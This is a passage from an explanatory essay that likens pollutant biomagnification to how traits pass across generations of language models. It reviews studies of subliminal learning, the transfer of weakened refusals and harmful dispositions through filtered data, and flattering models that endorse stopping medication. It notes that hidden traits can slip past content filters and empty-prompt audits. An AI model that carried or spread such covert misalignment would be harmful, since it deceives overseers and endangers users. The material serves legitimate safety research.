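The BMF has no such ceiling, because it compares two daily rates. Mackay, Celsie and colleagues (2017) describe a 10-gram fish in *Bioconcentration, bioaccumulation, biomagnification and trophic magnification* that would reach about 2.2 times the chemical level in its food from diet alone, because it burns or excretes most of what it eats but keeps much of the chemical.

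How thoroughly an animal absorbs its food strongly affects how far contaminants can magnify in its body. Chen, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Do human individuals differ in their potential for lipophilic contaminant biomagnification?*, gave five people the same diet for five days. The oldest, a man of 58, absorbed 99% of the fat he ate, and the others absorbed 93% to 96%. This left far less fat in his gut to hold the PCBs, so the calculated limit on how far they could magnify was up to five times as high for him as for the others. With only five people, the study can't establish that age was the reason.

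For a trait to become concentrated in a similar way, some process has to discard ordinary outputs and keep those with the trait. The best candidate is selection, since developers often generate more answers than they need and keep the ones that a person or another model rates highest. A judge that favors warm answers may unintentionally select flattering ones, because flattering answers are often warm.

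Suppose the developer keeps answers with the trait w times as often as other answers, and the next model copies the selected set perfectly. Each generation then multiplies the odds of the trait by w, where the odds are the number of answers with the trait for each answer without it. A trait in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. If w is 2, the odds after five generations are 32 to 99, or about 24% of answers. After ten generations, they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

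Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived this kind of multiplication from a standard model of choice. A user sees several outputs and picks one, and the probability of picking an output rises exponentially with how much the user likes it. With a very large number of outputs to choose from, the odds multiply exactly as in the example. With fewer outputs the effect is weaker, and an output's share can grow in a single round by at most a factor equal to the number of candidates. The image generator Midjourney, one of their examples, offers four pictures at a time. If one of the four has the trait and users favour it two to one over each of the others, they pick it two times in five instead of one in four. While the trait is rare, its share therefore grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round, and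 it reaches roughly 10% after five rounds instead of 24%.

Imperfect copying works against selection. While a trait is rare, the full step factor is about w times the original four-part product, so a twofold preference only just offsets a transfer ratio of 0.5.

Unselected fresh data also weakens the effect of selection, by an amount that depends heavily on its share of the training data. Suppose again that w is 2 and copying is perfect, but that part of each generation's training data is fresh material with the trait in 1% of it. With 75% fresh data, the trait settles at about 1.5%. With 50% it settles at about 7%, and with 10% at about 80%. The sharp rise comes at around 50% fresh data, where the share of selected data multiplied by w passes 1.

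Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, proved a similar contrast when users also come to like what they see more often. Without fresh data, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually replaces all the others. With enough fresh data, every chain ends in the same stable mixture, wherever it began.

Selection can also happen without a judge, through the way a program turns probabilities into outputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in healthcare that contain no clue to whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. The training data labels two thirds of them as nurses. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will also label two thirds as nurses, so the bias doesn't grow. But if the model always gives the likeliest label, it will label all of them as nurses.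 If those labels become the next model's training data, the share labeled as nurses will have risen from two thirds to 100% in one generation.

### What corresponds to slow elimination?

A fish that eliminates a chemical slowly still carries some of what it ate months ago. Similarly, a model's weights retain the effects of earlier training, but these pass to the next generation only if the developer continues from those weights. In a fresh restart, each generation begins from the same clean starting model, so a trait can reach it only through the data. In continued training, each generation begins from its predecessor's weights. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested both arrangements on professional biographies. Under continued training, they discarded each round's synthetic text before generating the next, but its influence persisted through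 the weights.

Suppose each round of training moves a model halfway from its starting behaviour to the behaviour in its data. The teacher has a trait at 20 points, and its outputs show the trait at full strength. A student that starts from zero reaches 10 points, and its own student, also starting from zero, reaches 5. A student that continues from the teacher's weights starts at 20, trains on data at 20 and stays there. Keeping the teacher's weights therefore raises the step factor from 0.5 to 1, so the trait stops fading but does not grow.

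Growth requires a repeated push. Suppose preference training always favours answers that show the trait 10 points more strongly than the current model does, and half of that push takes effect in each round. Under continued training, a lineage that starts clean gains 5 points a round and reaches 50 after ten. With fresh restarts, the same push takes the trait to 5 points, then 7.5, and it levels off at 10. The steady-level formula agrees with both results. In each case c is 5. With restarts, m is 0.5 and the limit is 10. Under continued training, m is 1, so the formula divides by zero and there is no limit. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) similarly found that traits in preference training often grew under continued training but mostly did not after restarts.

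The two arrangements also differ when the data becomes clean. Restarting from a fresh model removes the 20-point trait at once. Continuing to train the existing model on the clean data leaves 10 points after one round and 5 after two, much as a contaminated fish takes time to recover on clean food.

### Where the structures differ

Conservation of mass doesn't apply to training data, because the data is a copy. A teacher loses nothing by generating it and can supply a hundred students, so a trait can weaken in every student and still become more widespread. If the step factor m is 0.5 and each teacher has ten students, each student has half as much of the trait as its teacher, but ten times as many models have it. Because m measures only the change in the trait's strength from teacher to student, it doesn't show how many models have the trait.

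A trait's rate cannot exceed 100%, a limit that pollutant concentrations in wild animals never come near. A trait that appears in 60% of answers and grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step would reach 72%, then 86%, then 104%, which is impossible. Odds have no upper limit, so they are the better scale for common traits. In the selection example, the trait's share almost doubles in the first generation but rises only from 84% to 91% in the tenth, although the judge's preference is equally strong throughout. A step factor that falls towards 1 as the rate nears 100% is therefore not evidence that the selection pressure has eased.

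A trait can also fall below its baseline, which a concentration can't do if the baseline is zero. Training against flattery might produce a model that disagrees with users more than a clean model does. Then x would be negative, and the next student could inherit the overcorrection.

Most importantly, a later generation resembles a higher trophic level only in its place in the order. Predators tend to be fatter than their prey and to eliminate chemicals more slowly, but a tenth-generation model doesn't consistently differ from a first-generation one in any similar way. It may be the same size, or smaller if the developer wanted a cheaper model. If its step factor is higher, the cause must be the data, the training procedure or the strength of the trait.

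### Four predictions

The comparison leads to four predictions that experiments could contradict.

If conditions stay the same and there is no fresh contamination, a trait should change by a similar factor in each generation, rather than by a similar number of points. Its logarithm should then follow a straight line, as in the plots that ecologists use to calculate trophic magnification factors. One result fits this prediction poorly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of students. Mentions of owls fell from 100% of test answers in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students. At that rate almost none would have remained by the tenth generation, but the figure was 21.1%. The first step was unusual because the teachers had learned from text about owls, while every student learned only from numbers.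 But even after that step, the average share retained per generation rose from 0.86 in the earlier generations to 0.93 in the later ones. A factor measured from a single step can therefore be a poor guide to a whole lineage.

*Imitation alone does not concentrate a trait.* If every student restarts from a clean model and trains on an unselected sample of its teacher's output, the trait should hold steady or fade. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof from the study of how languages evolve that, under certain assumptions, a model that trains repeatedly on its own output amplifies the biases it started with. This amplification belongs in c in the equation because it comes from the starting model, not the altered teacher. It would also appear in a control lineage with an unaltered teacher. Growth that appeared only in the lineage with the altered teacher would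 count against the prediction.

*Selection and retained weights can make a trait grow.* The clearest test would use one teacher and change one thing at a time. Choosing training examples with a judge that favours the trait, instead of at random, should raise the trait's odds in each generation by roughly the strength of the judge's preference, less any loss in copying. Continuing to train the same model, instead of starting afresh each generation, should stop the trait from fading. It should also let the effect of a repeated push accumulate, whereas restarts would hold that effect to a fixed level.

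A trait takes time to fade after its source is cut off. If fresh contamination stops but each model still learns from the one before, a trait at 10 points takes about seven generations to fall to 5 when m is 0.9. When m is 0.18, less than a fifth of the trait would remain after one generation. This lag should disappear if the developer restarts from a clean model and also stops using the lineage's outputs. If the trait still appeared after that, either the data or the starting model was less clean than the developer thought.

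## How much of a trait passes from one model to the next?

The transfer ratio is the hardest part of the step factor to predict. A developer may know how much training data came from a given teacher, but not how much of the teacher's behaviour will come with it. Experiments since 2025 have shown that even text that never touches on a trait often has a nonzero transfer ratio for it, at least when teacher and student are closely related.

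### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (instructions that come before a user's message) to make a model favour owls. They had this model, the teacher, continue short lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on only those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before training. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

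In the experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each teacher wrote 30,000 replies. The filter removed between 23% and 38% of them, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. A control student trained on numbers the same model wrote without an owl prompt, to test whether training on numbers alone could change a model's favourite animal. The researchers also looked for traces of the trait that the filter might have missed. Language models acting as classifiers could not reliably detect it, and people who read many of the examples found no sign of it.

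Harmful dispositions pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions because it had been trained on insecure code. They trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, after removing those with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still became harmful. In another version, they used the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions with nothing harmful in them. Students trained on these solutions also gave harmful answers, while students of normal teachers did not.

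*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Students of an owl-favouring teacher named owls in 30.7% of their answers on average, up from 1.1% before training. For whales the rate rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, but for cats only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Results varied widely between repeat runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for owls and 30 for whales. Training on numbers from a malicious teacher had a more consistent effect, raising the share of harmful answers from zero to 29.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

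The trait that increases most in the student is often closely related to the teacher's trait rather than identical to it. Zhao and Zhong (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers became in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore underestimate what passed, much as testing a bird only for DDT will miss the DDE its body has made from the DDT.

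### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on a teacher's number can pass on a preference. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls equals a, and the number it writes equals a + b. Training a teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number to 1. A student that starts from the same weights is then trained to write 1. Raising either weight would work, but gradient descent, the standard training method, raises both equally. The student ends with a and b at 0.5, so it has half of the teacher's liking for owls even though it trained only on a number.

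Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Write θ for the shared starting weights, θ + t for the teacher's weights after one small training step, and θ + s for the student's after one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs. Then

s · t ≥ 0

where s · t means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. In the toy example t is (1, 0), s is (0.5, 0.5) and s · t is 0.5. A positive value means that the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, and the theorem rules out a negative one, whatever the outputs are about.

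Let J be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's weight change t shifts its outputs from the original model's by roughly Jt. The student's step s applies the transpose of J to that difference, so s is proportional to JᵀJt. That makes s · t proportional to the squared length of Jt, which can't be negative.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's movement, towards the teacher, but not its size. It therefore can't supply a transfer ratio, and the movement could be too small to notice. The theorem also assumes that the student copies the teacher's exact output probabilities, whereas the owl students trained on filtered samples of text. But Cloud and colleagues found that the student of a small network that reads handwritten digits learned to recognize digits, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's scores for them.

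The argument fails if the models don't share a starting point. Suppose another toy model also stores its preference for owls in a, but outputs the number b − a. Training it to output 1 moves b to 0.5 and a to −0.5, so the same training reduces its preference for owls.

### The barrier between model families

Real models behave much as the toy example suggests. Cloud and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 nano student picked up the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher when trained on numbers the teacher had generated, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. Preferences also didn't pass between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved set of weights.

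Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which are open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences. To make transfer more likely, the researchers had each student model score the sequences, then trained it on the 10,000 it scored as carrying the strongest sign of the trait. Each cell gives the percentage of answers naming owls, then the percentage of harmful answers.

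| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 / 45.2 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Llama | 1.0 / 0.4 | 6.8 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 0.4 |
| Gemma | 2.1 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 29.3 / 8.2 |

Untrained Qwen and Llama name owls about 1% of the time, so almost none of the owl preference passed between those two families. The malicious trait barely passed to Llama, even from a Llama teacher.

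Pollutants have no such barrier. DDD is the same molecule in plankton, fish and grebes, and it passes from one species to another, although species differ in how fast they get rid of it. A pollutant that behaved like the owl preference would build up only in animals that eat their own species. The transfer ratio in the equation therefore depends on the pair of models as much as on the trait. The barrier is also weakest where long lineages are most likely, because a developer that trains each release on the last one's output may well start them all from the same weights.

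### The closest measurement to a biomagnification factor

Calculating a transfer ratio requires the teacher's rate as well as the student's, so the owl rates above aren't transfer ratios. König and colleagues measured both rates and controlled how strong the trait was in the teacher.

The researchers first recorded a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, for 148 harmful requests and 165 harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction associated with refusing. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less, and larger multiples weaken refusal further. The researchers weakened refusal in each teacher to five different degrees and collected its answers to as many as 1,000 harmless questions. They then gave the students 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard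 test set, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with and the transfer ratio (τ) calculated from those percentages. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, τ is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61, where 6 is the control student's rate and 4 is the normal teacher's.

| Weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen τ | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama τ |
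|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The table leaves out the mildest weakening, 0.05, because it changed the teachers too little to give a meaningful ratio. Each student's data came entirely from its teacher, and no corrective training followed, so τ is also the step factor here. It is below 1 in every row.

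The smaller figures are rough because there were only 100 test requests. The Qwen student at 12% complied with six more requests than the control student, a difference that could be due to chance. The 60% figure is much more secure, since its 95% confidence interval is 50% to 69%, while the control's is 3% to 13%. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so König and colleagues trust the Llama ratio of 0.25 more than the ratio of 0.32.

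The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, differ in how transfer begins. Qwen students grew steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama students hardly changed until the teacher reached some level between 45% and 94%, a range in which nothing was measured. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training resists the signal until it is strong enough. A student can also begin to change before it gives more harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that training on a malicious teacher's numbers shifted a newer Llama model's internal measure of the trait, while its harmful answers stayed below 1%. If something similar happened here, a Llama student could pass a safety test and still have moved partway towards its teacher.

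Some of the transfer may not have been subliminal. Answers to harmless questions are ordinary prose, and a teacher with weakened refusals may write fewer warnings and caveats, which a student could copy directly. The researchers also did not weaken a teacher in a random direction for comparison, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the teacher in any direction.

### What the ratios suggest for a chain

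The Qwen figures allow a rough forecast. The most weakened teacher, at 92%, produced a student at 60%. If that student became a teacher, its nearest match in the table would be the teacher at 59%, whose student reached 25%. The nearest match to that student is the teacher at 23%, whose student reached 12%. The forecast is therefore 92%, 60%, 25% and 12%, compared with 6% for a control student. Measured above the baseline, the trait falls from 88 points to 6 in three steps, leaving about 7% of the original. A constant ratio of 0.61 would have left 23%. On the Llama figures, the trait would be almost gone after two steps.

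This forecast is inferred from single steps. König and colleagues trained no second generation, and they list as an open question whether small effects would add up to large ones over repeated distillation. The forecast assumes that a student at 60% teaches in the same way as a model that researchers have weakened to 59%. But the student's refusals are weaker because its weights have changed, whereas the teacher kept its original weights and had a constant subtraction applied to its activations. The ratio may not always fall, either. In the ten-generation owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, the share of the trait that survived each step rose in the later generations.

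### Is it an artifact of cheap training?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits how many independent patterns the correction can combine. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, rank-8 LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The students did so in 1.0% of answers at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, produced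 no effect.

The result also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student with a rate of 50.4% was trained and tested with Qwen's standard prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". When the researchers tested the same student with an empty prompt, its rate was 12.9%. When they used a prompt that named ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9% at rank 8. A transfer ratio from one test can therefore be badly wrong for the same student in another setting.

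Later work has weakened the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues compared all ranks using 10,000 examples and a single learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. When later experiments tuned the learning rate for each rank, low ranks acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, and every rank from 2 to 256 acquired it from 250,000. Full fine-tuning caught up as the data grew towards a million examples. The extra examples had to be distinct, since 40 rounds on the original 10,000 had less effect than two rounds on 25,800 distinct examples.

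The effect also occurs with full fine-tuning, though LoRA produces it with far less data. Full fine-tuning offers some protection when the dataset is small, but a developer with millions of synthetic examples shouldn't rely on it.

### What changes inside the student

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect through steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that push a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations. König and colleagues used one to weaken refusals. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher largely as a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the numbers the teacher generates.

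Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, a student trained on the teacher's numbers no longer picked up the preference. When they replaced the prompt with the vector alone, the student did pick it up. In the student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the preference, though they acknowledge that this leaves a substantial part unexplained.

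The account helps to explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference for those whose vector changed the model's stated preference when researchers added it directly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and none of those preferences transferred. The account also explains the barrier between model families, because different models represent the same idea with different vectors. Adding a vector from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

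The theorem concerns plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues got no transfer with that method in language models. They got transfer only with methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. They trace this to a few weights with very large gradients, which drown out the weak signal from the trait. The result is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't determine how large the movement will be, and another group has reported transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning.

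### Which parts of the data matter?

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the part of the number data that carries a teacher's preference. Teachers with different favourite animals would write the same thing at most positions and differ at about 5% to 18%. Training a student only on these "divergence tokens" still passed on the preference, while training on everything else passed on little or nothing. Adjusting a single early layer of the student was enough for transfer. Rewording the prompts mostly suppressed the effect, as did mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference.

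Each training example passes on very little of a trait. Liu and colleagues scored every number sequence by how much more likely it was under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. The score correlated weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the effect of one training step on that sequence. They then split the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's score and how far its student moved towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85, because random effects largely cancel over many steps while small, consistent effects accumulate.

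These explanations mostly fit together, since one describes the change in the student and the others describe the data that causes it. A newer experiment, reported by Long and Paulo (2026) in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, is harder to fit in because it used no teacher. They generated random numbers, estimated how training on each one would affect a small Llama model's favourite animal, and excluded the 27% estimated to reduce its preference for elephants most. After training on the rest, the model chose elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%. The effect didn't come from only a few influential numbers, and the numbers that worked best differed between models and even between runs of the same training recipe.

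The random numbers contained no preference for elephants. The model acquired one because of how its own weights responded to the numbers, a process with no counterpart in ecology.

### Transfer through ordinary language

The barrier between families is much weaker for ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with existing datasets for preference training, in which each request comes with a better answer and a worse one. They gave a model a system prompt with some trait and measured how much the prompt increased its preference for the better answer. In symbols, the score of a pair is

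[log P(better | trait prompt) − log P(worse | trait prompt)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If the model finds the better answer twice as likely as the worse one without the trait prompt, and three times as likely with it, the score is log 1.5. They kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them.

The student behaved as though it had the trait prompt, although nobody had written the answers with the trait in mind. The effect also appeared when the student and the scoring model had different architectures, probably because different models learn many of the same associations from human language, whereas their associations with particular three-digit numbers are mostly accidents of training. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which unsafe behaviour passed from one model family to another through filtered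 records of AI agents at work. A developer that trains on output from another company's model therefore can't assume that different starting weights will keep that model's traits out.

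## Does a trait grow or fade when each model only imitates the last?

If every generation starts from the same clean model and trains on an unselected sample of its teacher's output, the food-chain equation predicts that a trait will hold steady or fade. Two experiments from 2026 followed lineages of this kind for many generations, one with training text that openly displayed the trait and the other with text made up only of numbers.

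### Seven traits passed on in plain text

Roe and colleagues gave each model one of seven traits. Four would clearly matter in a real product: flattery, contempt for humanity, hopelessness, and a tendency to give harmful advice, which the models learned from examples of reckless financial tips. The other three were superstitious optimism, a gushing mystical style, and pessimism about Nvidia shares. The training examples were extreme. In one, a user plans to replace all their books with rocks, and the reply calls this a "genius move".

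Each lineage followed the same steps:

1. Fine-tune a clean model on a small set of examples that display the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Give the seed model a set of neutral prompts and collect what it writes.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the clean model on that text alone.
4. Collect text from the new model, train another fresh copy on it, and repeat.

In the chat version, the prompts were questions about work, health and everyday decisions. The document version was a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web pages. There, the models continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, into a full document.

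After each cycle, the researchers asked the new model 12 questions that gave the trait a chance to appear, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scoring. The rule is generous because a single high cycle is enough, but it can't detect growth in a seed model that already scores above 85. The researchers partly avoided this problem by making several seed models, ranging from barely to strongly affected.

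In most runs the trait held steady or faded, and the amount of training text made a large difference. When each new model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the mystical style stayed at roughly the same strength. With enough seed examples, it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. The step factor in the equation was close to 1 when students had plenty of text to copy and often lower when they had little.

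Growth was rare. In the document version, 12 of 270 runs met the definition: five for the mystical style, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for harmful advice. Small changes could reverse the outcome. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

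### Why a few runs grew

Roe and colleagues reran chat experiments in which a trait had grown to see whether it would grow again. Some repeats kept the original seed model and changed only the random choices in later sampling and training. Others also retrained the seed model. The table shows how many of the repeats with fresh restarts had the trait grow again.

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
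|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flattery | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Mystical style | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 27 of 140 | 1 of 140 |

For most traits, chance probably explains much of the original growth. A sample of 30 answers can happen to include several unusually strong ones, and the next model then learns from those. But hopelessness grew again in two thirds of the repeats from the same seed model, so something about those seed models must have favoured growth.

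The last column makes growth look more fragile than it may be. The seed models acquired hopelessness very abruptly. With 14 examples they reached a score of 5, with 16 they reached 40, and with 18 they passed 80. A retrained seed model therefore often failed to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. The repeats show that the starting point was hard to recreate, but they provide little evidence about how reliably a trait would grow in a model that had acquired it.

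When a trait did grow, the text usually got worse. One lineage scored almost the maximum for superstitious optimism, but its answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. Models that grew more hopeless kept repeating apologies, and the documents with harmful advice became short and repetitive. A developer would notice most of this before releasing the model. Flattery was more worrying because the models that became more flattering still wrote fluently, though they relied on stock phrases of praise. They also endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

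Roe and colleagues used open-ended prompts, which they found made growth more likely, so it is reassuring that growth was still rare. But they trained on small datasets, used rank-16 LoRA and tested only the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The results could differ for large-scale pretraining.

A bias already in the starting model may also behave differently from an implanted trait. In the half of their biography study that restarted from a fresh model each round, Proskurina and colleagues found that a measure of gender bias in recognizing people's professions rose from 13.2 to between 16 and 18 after one round. It then fluctuated in one version of the experiment and rose slowly to about 19 in the other. These results also don't cover models that keep their weights between rounds. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*,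 Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that safe models became steadily more willing to answer harmful requests when they repeatedly trained on their own predictions, made with a harmless cue.

### Ten generations of owls

A student model can easily copy a trait that appears openly in its training text. Subliminal learning, where the trait isn't apparent in the text, is a harder test of persistence. Until recently, the evidence for it covered only a single step from teacher to student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) called it worthwhile to investigate whether traits persist over several rounds of distillation, and Vo and colleagues tested this with a preference for owls.

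They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. As in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, each teacher then continued 30,000 short lists of numbers, and a filter removed any reply that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on all the remaining replies. That student generated the numbers for the next student, and the chain continued for ten generations.

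The researchers gave each model 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. They asked each question three times and counted the answers that mentioned owls. None of the original model's 300 answers did.

| | Lineage 1 | Lineage 2 | Lineage 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 53.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% | 21.1% |

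The first step is a special case, since only the teachers learned from text about owls. Over the other nine steps, the average step factor is

(21.1 ÷ 55.6)<sup>1/9</sup> ≈ 0.90

and no correction for the baseline is needed, since the original model's rate was zero. At 0.90 per step, the trait halves about every six and a half generations. It also became patchier. The first students mentioned owls in response to between 15 and 18 of the 20 questions, but the tenth generation did so for only six to nine.

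These lineages were unusually favourable to the trait. Vo and colleagues picked the first in advance but chose the other two because a large share of their teachers' replies passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in the random choices made during training, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight named owls in every test answer. The teacher with the lowest share answered the number task mostly in words, which left its student only 444 examples, and the preference never became established in that lineage. The shortage of data was probably enough to explain this. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its students' owl rate fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an earlier set of questions, where the original model scored 2.5%.

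The step factor of 0.90 therefore describes lineages that had already passed the hardest step. It also comes from one strong, harmless preference in one model, trained with rank-16 LoRA. When Vo and colleagues gave the teachers larger adapters, the teachers wrote about owls in most of their replies to the number task. The filter removed those replies, and students trained on the rest hardly mentioned owls.

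### A decline that slows down

A constant step factor of 0.90 matches the owl rate at the start and end of the chain but not in between, because the share retained at each step rose from 86% before generation 5 to 93% after it. At generation 5, the constant factor predicts a rate of about 36%, but the actual rate was about 30%.

With only 60 answers per model, the owl rates are noisy, and not every lineage follows the average. In the second lineage, a constant factor fitted to all ten generations predicts a final owl rate of about 30%, but the actual rate was 18.3%. Vo and colleagues therefore don't claim that any particular curve fits the behaviour best. The data also can't show whether the owl rate would eventually reach zero or settle above it.

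A second measurement gives smoother results. Vo and colleagues built a probe that measures the trait in a model's activations instead of its answers. They first measured how learning about owls had shifted the teachers' activations on questions about animals, and used the average shift as a direction. The probe measured how far each student had moved along that direction from the original model. They built each lineage's direction from the other two teachers so that the lineage's own quirks wouldn't affect its measurement.

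The first students had between 71% and 80% of their teachers' probe value, and the tenth generation still had about 57%. The share kept at each step rose from 0.955 in the earlier generations to 0.985 in the later ones. A curve in which each doubling of the number of generations lowers the value by about 7% fits the data closely. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven generations, it predicted the last three to within 0.002. If the same curve continued to generation 100, the probe value would still be 45% of the teacher's. If each generation after the tenth instead kept a constant 0.985 of the previous one's value, only 15% would remain by then.

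The slowing might mean that some parts of the trait copy better than others. Suppose that half of the first student's preference passes on with a factor of 0.7 and the other half with a factor of 0.97. The trait would then retain about 87% of its strength per step over the first four steps and 93% over the next five, because the half with the lower factor fades faster. These numbers are chosen to fit, and Vo and colleagues didn't test the idea. Something similar happens in food chains, where animals break down some PCBs faster than others, so the mixture that reaches a predator contains a larger share of the persistent ones.

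### No owls under an empty prompt

All these owl rates come from tests with Qwen's standard system prompt, which was also used during training. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, they mentioned owls in three of 180. The three original teachers still named owls in 75% to 87% of answers under the empty prompt, so the test could detect the preference.

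Under the empty prompt, even the first students mentioned owls in only two of 180 answers, so the long chain didn't make the preference disappear. Vo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the students learned to show the preference only in the setting where they had trained. An empty prompt also sharply reduced the preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' single-step experiments.

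Under the empty prompt, however, the probe gave a positive reading on all 20 questions. The tenth generation's readings were 26% to 29% of the teachers' values. A positive reading doesn't prove that a model prefers owls, since a comparison direction built only from questions about dolphins also gave positive readings. In the lineage where the preference never took hold, readings were still 15% to 18% of the teacher's value under the standard prompt, but approximately zero under the empty prompt.

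A further test gives better evidence that the students still carried the preference. The researchers measured the difference between each tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's under the standard prompt. They then added that difference to the original model's activations while it answered with an empty prompt. The original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, whereas differences from the two control lineages had no effect. The students' weights therefore still held enough of the trait to produce owl answers, although the students gave none with an empty prompt. An auditor who tested only with an empty prompt would have passed all three lineages.

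### Comparison with pollutants that fade

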